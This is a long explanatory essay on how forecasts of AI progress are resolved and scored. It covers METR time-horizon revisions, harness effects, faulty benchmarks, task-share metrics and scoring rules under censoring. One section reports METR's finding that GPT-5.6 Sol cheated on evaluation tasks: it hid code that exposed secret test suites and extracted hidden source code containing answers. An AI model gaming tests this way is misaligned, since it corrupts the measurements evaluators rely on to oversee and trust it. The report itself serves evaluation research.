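The council would still be a panel, so forecasts of its verdicts would include beliefs about its errors, as LEAP's do. It also needs information that the forecasters lacked. A council that meets in 2031 could gather evidence that nobody had in 2026 about how much computing power went into the largest training run of 2030. But it may know hardly more than the forecasters did about how much risk of human extinction that run carried, in which case its verdict would be another forecast.

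## Benchmarks, time horizons and task shares as resolution sources

A question writer who distrusts panels and developers can use a published number to resolve the question instead. For example, resolving "Will any AI model have a 50% time horizon above 5 hours by the end of 2025?" doesn't require an opinion about intelligence. METR has to test the right models and publish the results, and the resolver has to look them up in a table after the cut-off date.

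Even so, the answer to this question depends on which METR estimate is used. In METR's figures at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had the longest horizon, at 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), which makes the answer no. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the same model's horizon at 320 minutes (5 hours 20 minutes), which makes the answer yes.

### Revisions of the measurement

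The higher figure came from a new version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, which rose for the recent models and fell for the oldest.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
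|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The change also affects forecasters who extrapolate, because the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

This doesn't mean the old figures were mistakes. The original 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours), so 320 minutes was well inside it. But a question with a 5-hour threshold resolves on the point estimate alone, which can easily fall on either side when the interval is this wide.

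A second revision, in March 2026, did correct a mistake in the code that fits METR's success curves. The code wrongly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours (according to Aigazine) to 11 hours 59 minutes. A question on whether its horizon had reached 12 hours would have resolved yes in February and no in March.

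In a post about the correction, METR (2026) tried other defensible ways of calculating the same horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems. A model can also get strictly better and receive a shorter horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The model's few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

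Question writers can at least choose which value counts. If they choose the first one METR publishes, nobody can reopen the question, but an error like the penalty stays in the result. If they choose the one on METR's website on a stated date, that value includes any corrections made by then, but also reflects any changes to the tasks.

### The end of the scale

A benchmark can only measure models that fail some of its tasks. METR warns that values above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 are unreliable, and the suite has few tasks that long. The Decoder counts only five of 16 hours or longer among the 228, and none longer than 30 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in the spring of 2026, which resolves a question about a 12-hour horizon but not one about a 24-hour horizon. METR (2026) had already described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its progress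 report for February.

METR is also least certain about the length of the long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By its analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's attempt to correct for the noise suggested lowering those horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

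Coverage is another limit. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and in August 2026 its tracker listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the models that had no horizon. A question about "the best model" is therefore about the best model METR has measured. Sometimes METR tests a model in a way that yields no Time Horizon 1.1 figure. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks chosen for their bearing on AI research.

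METR has since extended the scale in a capability update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The additions were badly needed, but they bring back the problem of revisions. A horizon question that was open on 20 November now spans two sets of tasks, and its resolver has to know which one counts.

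### Cheating and harnesses

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. In its intermediate submissions, Sol sometimes hid code that revealed the contents of a task's secret test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, but it also reported results under two other rules (METR, 2026).

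| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

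METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgement was sensible, but a question that names METR's measurement as its source doesn't usually allow a judgement to be used instead.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently an AI system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model had a score of 99.9% on the "Provider Adapter" harness, a layer of software that rival developers can't use, and 62.7% on the benchmark's neutral "Standard" harness, according to Live Science. The question "Will an AI system score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" is therefore ambiguous, because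 it doesn't name a harness. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, though the Provider Adapter score arguably shows more of what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well.

Harness effects aren't always this large. METR changed its testing software when it introduced the new suite, and compared the old and new software on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, both well inside the confidence intervals. METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores for only two of the five models it compared.

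### Faulty test problems

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, checked by professional developers. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that wrote correct code every time might score no more than about 84%. It could score higher by luck or by remembering the published answers, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

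Forecasters who predicted scores on this benchmark were unknowingly predicting, in part, the effects of its defects. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found it "slightly puzzling" that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that flawed problems were the cause, because separate analyses had put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. The audit makes flawed problems a considerably more plausible explanation.

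FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, needed a larger repair. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left the hardest tier with 43 problems, down from an original 50. A correction can turn a model's failure into a success or the reverse, and many corrections may have changed no model's result, so the 42% doesn't measure how wrong the old scores were. A question about the "FrontierMath score" in 2026 now needs to specify the version.

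### Partial and late results

Sometimes the number needed to resolve a question doesn't exist by the resolution date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. One question was about the best average score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", a set of machine-learning problems scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. The question resolved at 1.13, but that is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that two newer models might have done better if anyone had tested them.

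The missing tasks could have changed the result a great deal. An average of 1.13 over five tasks is a total of 5.65. If Gemini had made no progress on the other two, its average over seven would have been $5.65/7 \approx 0.81$. Epoch lists a theoretical maximum for each task, and the two highest are 2.53 and 2.51, so the average could not have exceeded

$$\frac{5.65 + 2.53 + 2.51}{7} \approx 1.53.$$

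A score near either end is unlikely. Still, if the question had been whether AI would beat the reference solutions on average, the five tasks alone wouldn't have settled it, because Gemini would have needed to average about 0.68 on the missing two.

The OSWorld question, about everyday computer tasks, shows that late evidence can change how a question resolves. Epoch published a result of 66.3% and later amended it to 72.6%. Survey respondents were told that the human score was 72.4%, or 267 of 369 tasks. So "Will AI match people on OSWorld by the end of 2025?" would have resolved no at first and then yes, by a margin smaller than one task.

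Some of the same survey's starting values were also out of date or in dispute. The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, they refused to count a reported 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem, yet Epoch's summary lists 71.7% as a baseline. In May 2025 the organisers said the question about OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its categories, but Epoch's final table lists it as a yes.

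### Shares of code and research

A question about a task share needs a defined denominator and someone who can count it. For example, Google's chief executive told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. "New code" and "merged code" may not mean the same thing, and neither figure measures AI's share of programming work, much of which is debugging and deciding what to build.

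The denominator can also grow. Suppose a company's engineers write 100,000 lines of code a month, then adopt an AI system that adds another 400,000 a month in tests, tools and experiments that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineers write as much as they used to, so the 80% share doesn't mean that AI has replaced four-fifths of their work.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This is closer to what people want to know than a count of lines of code, but someone has to decide what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate another model's work, or work written in a style like its own. If Anthropic changed the rater, the index could change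 even if the research didn't. Outside researchers could check the ratings fairly by rating a random sample of the same work without knowing the model's ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports success rates instead of a share. Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the rate varies by kind of work. In one breakdown, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a team divided its requests equally between those two, the overall rate would be 52%. If the team then shifted to 80% monitoring because those requests succeed more often, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. A question about the overall rate should therefore specify the mix of tasks, or ask about each kind separately.

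Outsiders can rarely check any of these figures. The most serious attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that, very roughly, AI progress there was twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The assessment is still worth more than a self-report, because people who had no role in producing the numbers saw the underlying evidence. But anyone who resolves a forecast from the published version has to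 trust METR on most of it.

As with OpenAI's risk levels, a forecaster can instead predict what the company will *publish*. "Will Anthropic report by June 2027 that Claude leads more than half of its AI research?" should resolve cleanly, unless Anthropic stops publishing the index.

### One horizon question, rewritten

The question "Will the best 50% time horizon exceed 24 hours by 31 December 2026?" has several of these problems, even though it looks clear.

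For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depends on how the resolver treats cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is 11.3 hours and Sol doesn't meet the threshold, so the question stays open until another model does or the year ends. If the resolver discards the cheating attempts, the horizon is 71 hours and the answer is yes. If they count as successes, the horizon is more than eleven times the threshold and the answer is also yes. A resolver might also refuse to use any of these figures, because METR said none of them was a robust measurement. A resolver who checked only METR's tracker in mid-August would have found no entry for Sol, when the update log still ended on 8 May.

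Even a resolver who chooses the right scoring rule could give the wrong answer, because both intervals include 24 hours. If we treat each interval as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 11.3 hours with an upper limit of 40 leaves about a 12% chance that the true horizon is above 24 hours, and an estimate of 71 hours with a lower limit of 13 leaves about a 10% chance that it is below 24.

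A careful writer in July 2026, who had read the Sol report, could have put it like this:

> Will METR publish, by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026, a 50% time horizon above 24 hours for any AI model? The estimate must come from Time Horizon 1.1, with the curve-fitting method that METR has used since 3 March 2026, but if METR releases a replacement suite before the cut-off, only estimates on the replacement count from that day on. The question uses the point estimate that treats cheating attempts as failures, on the harness that METR uses for its main figure. A bound such as "at least 30 hours" counts as 30 hours. An estimate does not count if METR describes it as unreliable or says that the suite cannot measure that length reliably. The value on METR's website at the cut-off decides the outcome, and later changes do not reopen the question. If METR has no suite at the cut-off that it considers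 reliable at 24 hours, the question is void.

This version is much clumsier than the original, but two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree on the result. The answer for Sol is now clear, since neither 71 nor 270 hours counts. METR's November update would trigger the replacement rule.

The fallback is the most debatable part. On Time Horizon 1.1 alone, the question could only resolve as void, because its estimates are reliable only up to 16 hours. That's better than a "no" that would mean METR had run out of long tasks. But the question is most likely to be void if models improve faster than METR can write tasks, so forecasters who expected fast progress would lose credit when they were right. Lowering the threshold into the reliable range wouldn't have helped in July, since Mythos Preview had already reached the top of that range. The 80% horizon would have been a better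 target. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's at about 4 hours, which left room for progress on the existing tasks.

### Measured rates of bad questions

The best recent figures on how often such problems spoil a question come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). In this study, AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 forecasting questions from news articles and from the written reasoning behind revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies. Other agents then removed duplicates and rejected questions that were vague, trivial or hard to resolve, which left 1,499. A few months later, another set of agents resolved these.

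An expert forecaster checked a random 100 by hand. Three should have been annulled. In two of those cases the named source didn't publish the required data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The automatic resolver got four of the 100 wrong: it gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions. Bosse and colleagues start from a uniform prior, so their estimates are

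$$\frac{3+1}{100+2} \approx 3.9\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4+1}{100+2} \approx 4.9\%$$

for faulty questions and wrong resolutions respectively. They put Metaculus's historical rate of annulment at about 8%, and claim that their system produces sound questions more often than Metaculus does. With only 100 checked questions the claim is weak, because the 95% interval for their own rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4% and so includes 8%.

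The kind of mistake may be more useful to know than the rate. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving, and they would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept a search result without checking whether the question allowed that source. On a question about an AI benchmark, such an agent would probably take the first headline score it found and overlook the harness or the scoring rule.

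These rates are probably too low for AI questions. The sample's questions covered topics such as regulation, markets, court cases and hurricanes, and ran for less than three months. A central bank or a weather service rarely changes its scale in that time, but METR changed its suite, corrected its method and reached the end of its scale within about four months. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for AI benchmarks, but in the 2025 survey, two of the five benchmark questions, RE-Bench and OSWorld, had incomplete or later amended results.

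### The gap between the number and the capability

Even if a question avoids all these faults, its resolution establishes only what a model scored. The forecaster may have cared about something else, such as whether AI can do a researcher's job. This is a validity problem, because the score is a proxy for the capability. A forecast can be right about the score while people draw the wrong conclusion about the capability.

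METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times were skilled but new to the task, more like freelancers in their first week than employees who know the code. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. One of the method's main authors wrote in a METR (2026) note on its limits that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

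Naam tried to measure the gap with data from inside two companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He finds that the horizons expected from the models' general capability scores are 41 and 33 times longer.

The size of that gap depends on an extrapolation, because METR had not measured horizons that long. If we use the 4 hours for Mythos Preview instead, the ratio to OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15. Naam notes an earlier estimate that an expert in the field might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would account for much of the gap. But OpenAI's data run to October 2026, and its models by then were presumably better than Mythos Preview, so the true ratio is probably above 15. The exact ratio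 is uncertain, but it would be hard to explain the whole gap this way.

The charts may correctly measure something other than what most readers have in mind, although Naam concludes that they are wrong. If the ratio between benchmark and workplace time horizons were steady, forecasters could correct for it by dividing. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend. Those are only a few months of data from one company, but if he is right, a forecaster could predict METR's numbers perfectly for years while becoming steadily worse at predicting what AI does for research.

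METR has started to include tasks that are closer to real research. In one of the new ones, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. That result may be better evidence about automated research than another doubling of the time horizon on programming tasks would be. But it depended on human judgment, so a question that resolves on such a task again needs a judge.

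## How the two kinds of question are scored

The choice of scoring rule depends on the form of the forecast, which may be a single probability, a probability for each of several levels, or a distribution over years or hours. The four rules below all measure penalties, so lower scores are better. All four are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. When a panel settles the question, however, the belief they should report is how they expect the panel to rule.

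### Four scoring rules

In symbols, the Brier score for a yes/no question is

$$B = (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability of "yes" and $y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, writing in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

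$$L = -\ln p(\text{outcome}).$$

Under the log score, someone who gave an event 80% is penalized 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The penalty has no upper limit, so the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. When the answer is a date or a number, $p$ is the forecast's probability density at the outcome, meaning how much probability per year or per hour the forecaster put there.

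Both of these rules ignore the order of the levels on a scale. The ranked probability score takes it into account. Edward Epstein introduced it to meteorology in 1969, according to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014). For $K$ levels,

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - O_k)^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the forecast probability that AI will be at level $k$ or below, and $O_k$ is 1 if it turns out to be at level $k$ or below and 0 otherwise. In effect, the rule splits the scale into yes/no questions ("level 1 or below?", "level 2 or below?" and so on) and adds up their Brier scores. With only two levels it is the same as the Brier score, as the National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* points out.

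Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to five levels, and AI reaches level 3:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of this level or below | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Outcome at this level or below | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |

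Her penalty is 0.20. If AI reaches level 4 instead, the third entry in the bottom row becomes $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and the penalty is 0.60. If AI gets no further than level 1, the penalty is 1.40. (Some software divides by the number of levels minus one. Pocernich, in *rps*, documents a version that does this, and it would report the 0.20 as 0.05.)

The score on a single yes/no question is the same for a near miss and a far one. The same forecaster gives a 30% probability to level 4 or above. If AI falls short, her Brier score on that question is 0.09, whether AI is at level 3 or still at level 1.

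The order of the levels also matters when two forecasters gave the same probability to the result. Suppose a rival swaps two of her numbers, giving 0.4 to level 1 and 0.1 to level 3. If AI reaches level 4, both gave that result 0.2, so their log scores are equal. Their Brier scores, summed over all five levels, are equal too. But the rival's ranked score is worse, 1.02 against her 0.60, because he put more probability on level 1, far below the actual result.

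For a quantity on a continuous scale, such as a time horizon, the ranked score becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2 \, dx.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be $x$ or less, $y$ is the actual result, and $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. So the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the result be at most $x$?" over every $x$. If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

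The CRPS is in the same units as the forecast. If a forecast is 6 hours and the horizon turns out to be 12, the error is 6 hours. If a forecast is 12 minutes and the horizon turns out to be 24, the error is only 0.2 hours. Both forecasts are wrong by one doubling, but the second error would barely affect an average taken in hours. Epidemiologists have the same problem with growing case numbers, and *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) follows a recommendation to compute the CRPS on the logarithm of the cases. The CRPS for time horizons should also be computed on their logarithm.

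Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes that a scoring rule should give credit for near misses. He argues that a good forecast is close to the true probabilities, which we can't learn from a single match. If the home team has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of drawing, a forecast of exactly those probabilities is better than a forecast of a certain home win, even though the second scores better in nine matches out of ten. In two simulations, the log score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the Brier score or the ranked score.

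That is a good reason to use the log score when questions are scarce, as they are for AI. But nobody forecasting AI has the true probabilities, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. The choice of rule then depends on which errors matter. A ministry that has planned for level 4 is probably in less trouble if AI reaches level 3 than if it stays at level 1, so the ranked score suits the ministry better.

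### Scoring a date before the event

Forecasts of AGI's date are difficult to score before AGI arrives, because until then we know only that the date lies in the future. Statisticians call such an observation "censored". Leaving out events that haven't happened yet gives the wrong ranking of forecasts.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show this with simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products will fail. Two forecasters had the same information about each product, but one used it correctly and the other consistently predicted failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When scored on those products alone, the forecaster who was too early had a CRPS of 0.237 and the accurate one had 0.315, so the worse forecaster scored better. Anyone who grades AI forecasters only on milestones that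 AI has already reached makes the same mistake and favours people who expect everything early.

The correct method keeps the unfinished cases and scores what we know about them. If $\tau$ is the date of the evaluation, $f$ is the forecaster's density and $F(\tau)$ is her probability that the event happens by $\tau$, the log penalty is

$$L_\tau = \begin{cases} -\ln f(t) & \text{if the event happened at } t < \tau, \\ -\ln\big(1 - F(\tau)\big) & \text{if it has not happened yet.} \end{cases}$$

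The second line depends on only one number from the forecast. Suppose two people both gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, but one has a median date of 2040 and the other 2150. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, their penalties are identical. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for cases in which observation stops at varying times. In those cases, a proper score can identify the true distribution only over the period when an observer had some chance of seeing the event.

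Even a correct score can rank forecasters differently as time passes. Another of Taggart and colleagues' forecasters knew a lot about each product but consistently predicted failure too late. A second forecaster knew less but made the best use of what he knew. The first had the better CRPS at six months (0.380 against 0.440), and the second had the better CRPS at twelve months (0.920 against 0.943). A ranking of AGI forecasters in 2031 could similarly reverse by 2041 without any scoring error.

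Scoring also depends on whether the date is a median or a mean. Taggart and colleagues prove that evaluators can score medians fairly on censored data, but not means. An evaluator in 2031 can treat every median after 2031 as "later than 2031", but a mean depends on the far end of the distribution, which nobody has observed. So if a forecaster gives only an average, or "expected", AGI date, evaluators can't properly score it before AGI arrives.

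Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts the time after an early resolution as zeros. Anthony's question about weakly general AI runs from 2020 to 2200. If it resolved in January 2030, only ten of its 180 years would have real scores, so each forecaster's final score would be an eighteenth of their average over those ten years.

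The zeros stop people from gaming questions like "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve early only as a yes. Without them, forecasters could gain by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. But the zeros also leave forecasters with very little to gain on a question that may stay open until 2200.

Graded forecasts also have a censoring problem, because a test may give only a lower bound, such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. The same formula works here, so the log penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to 16 hours or more. Scoring the question this way would be better than voiding it, since it still penalises someone who was sure of a 5-hour horizon. But it can't distinguish a forecaster who expected 20 hours from one who expected 200.

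### How fast the evidence separates two forecasters

The difference between two forecasters' log scores measures how strongly an outcome favours one over the other. If the first gave the outcome a probability of $a$ and the second gave it $b$, the difference is $\ln(a/b)$, and the outcome favours the first by a factor of $a/b$. Someone who thought both were equally likely to be right should, after a result with a ratio of 10, consider the first ten times as likely to be right as the second.

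All the numbers in the next two comparisons are illustrative. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, and the other gives it 2%. Assume that everyone agrees each December on whether AGI has arrived. After five years without AGI, the second is ahead by

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.90}\right)^5 \approx 1.5 \text{ to } 1.$$

That is very little evidence for five years of waiting. Reaching 10 to 1 would take 27 years without AGI. The arrival of AGI would also provide only modest evidence. If it came in the sixth year, that year would favour the first forecaster by 5 to 1, but the five years without AGI before it would reduce her lead to about 3.3 to 1.

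Now take two forecasters of METR's time horizon. One expects it to double every 4 months, which makes 3 doublings in a year. The other expects it to double every 7 months, or about 1.71 doublings in a year. Each describes the uncertainty with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles three times in that year, the first is ahead by

$$\exp\left(\frac{(3 - 1.71)^2}{2 \times 0.6^2}\right) \approx 10 \text{ to } 1.$$

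Their CRPS values would be 0.14 and 0.95 doublings. One year of horizon data has separated this pair as much as 27 years without AGI would separate the other. (A result halfway between their forecasts, about 2.36 doublings, wouldn't separate them at all.)

The 10 to 1 ratio depends heavily on the standard deviation, and 0.6 doublings may be too small. METR's original 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 (110 to 1,268 minutes) corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings from measurement error alone. If both forecasters allowed for an independent error of that size, their total standard deviation would be about 1.1 doublings and the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. Some of the error should cancel because METR uses largely the same tasks to measure the horizon at the start and end of the year, so the ratio is probably between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1. Even a ratio of 2 to 1 after one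 year is better than 1.5 to 1 after five years.

Asking when AI will reach a nearby level distinguishes between forecasters almost as well as asking what level it will reach by a given date. Suppose the horizon starts at 1.5 hours, and the question is whether it will reach 8 hours, about 2.4 doublings away, within the year. The first forecaster's distribution gives this a probability of 84%, and the second's gives it 12%. If the horizon then doubles three times, to 12 hours, the answer is yes, which favours the first forecaster by about 7 to 1. Scoring the exact length of the horizon raises the ratio to 10 to 1. AGI dates separate forecasters slowly mainly because AGI is far away or unlikely in any given year.

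The horizon result also leaves open which of the forecasters is right about AGI. Suppose that people who expect AGI soon have a 60% chance of being in a world where horizons double every 4 months, and otherwise they double every 7. For people who expect AGI late, make it 40%. After a result that favours the 4-month trend by 10 to 1, the evidence for AGI coming soon is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 1.4 \text{ to } 1.$$

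That is about what we got from five years without AGI. Better horizon data could never raise the ratio above 1.5 to 1, because the limit comes from how weakly these people's views on AGI depend on the trend. If AGI and the trend were almost inseparable, horizon data would be excellent evidence about AGI. Forecasters could state, before they learn the horizon, how each possible result would change their AGI date. A reader would then know how much a good score on the graded question should count towards their view of AGI.

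### Correlated questions

As Bosse and colleagues point out, it takes many resolved questions to distinguish a good 70% forecast from a bad 60% one.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post by a Metaculus employee, uses simulation to estimate how many questions are needed to tell forecasters of different skill apart. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and the others add random noise to it. A forecaster whose answers differed from the true probabilities by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

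Those questions were independent, and questions about AI aren't. A single new model can set records in programming, mathematics and computer use in the same week, and a shortage of computing power could slow progress in all of them. For $n$ questions whose errors all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, the number of independent questions that would carry the same evidence is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

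Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Suppose each benchmark on its own would favour the 4-month forecaster by 10 to 1. Five independent benchmarks would together favour her by 100,000 to 1, but with a correlation of 0.7 they favour her by about 20 to 1. The 0.7 is a guess, but a lower correlation would still matter. At 0.3, five benchmarks are worth about 2.3 independent ones.

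Metaculus typically changes the weight of a tournament question that is highly correlated with the others. An organiser could also choose capabilities with less in common, such as robots' success at household tasks, the cost of running a model, and scores on a mathematics exam. Adding more AGI-date questions would help even less than adding more benchmarks. Ten questions with ten definitions of AGI would mostly depend on the same few breakthroughs, and until those happened, all ten would have the same answer each year.

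### Skill over a baseline

Comparing average scores isn't enough to tell whether people are better at graded forecasts or AGI dates, because some questions are easier than others. If an event happens with probability $b$ and a forecaster always says $b$, her expected Brier score is $b(1-b)$. This is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 about coin tosses, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing special about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who knows nothing special about the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and so appears better.

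Forecasters can get low Brier scores on yearly AGI questions because "no AGI this year" has been an easy answer. A forecaster who gives AGI a 2% chance each year scores 0.0004 for each year without it. An excellent forecaster of time horizons might average 0.15 because their yes/no questions have uncertain answers, so the AGI forecaster's lower score is not evidence of greater skill.

The usual remedy is a skill score, which compares a forecast with some simple reference. The National Weather Service gives the formula for rules whose best score is 0:

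$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the forecast}}{\text{score of the reference}}.$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the reference, and negative for a worse one. Weather forecasters commonly use persistence (no change) or climatology (the historical average) as the reference. For AI benchmarks, a forecast that the trend will continue is harder to beat than a forecast of no change.

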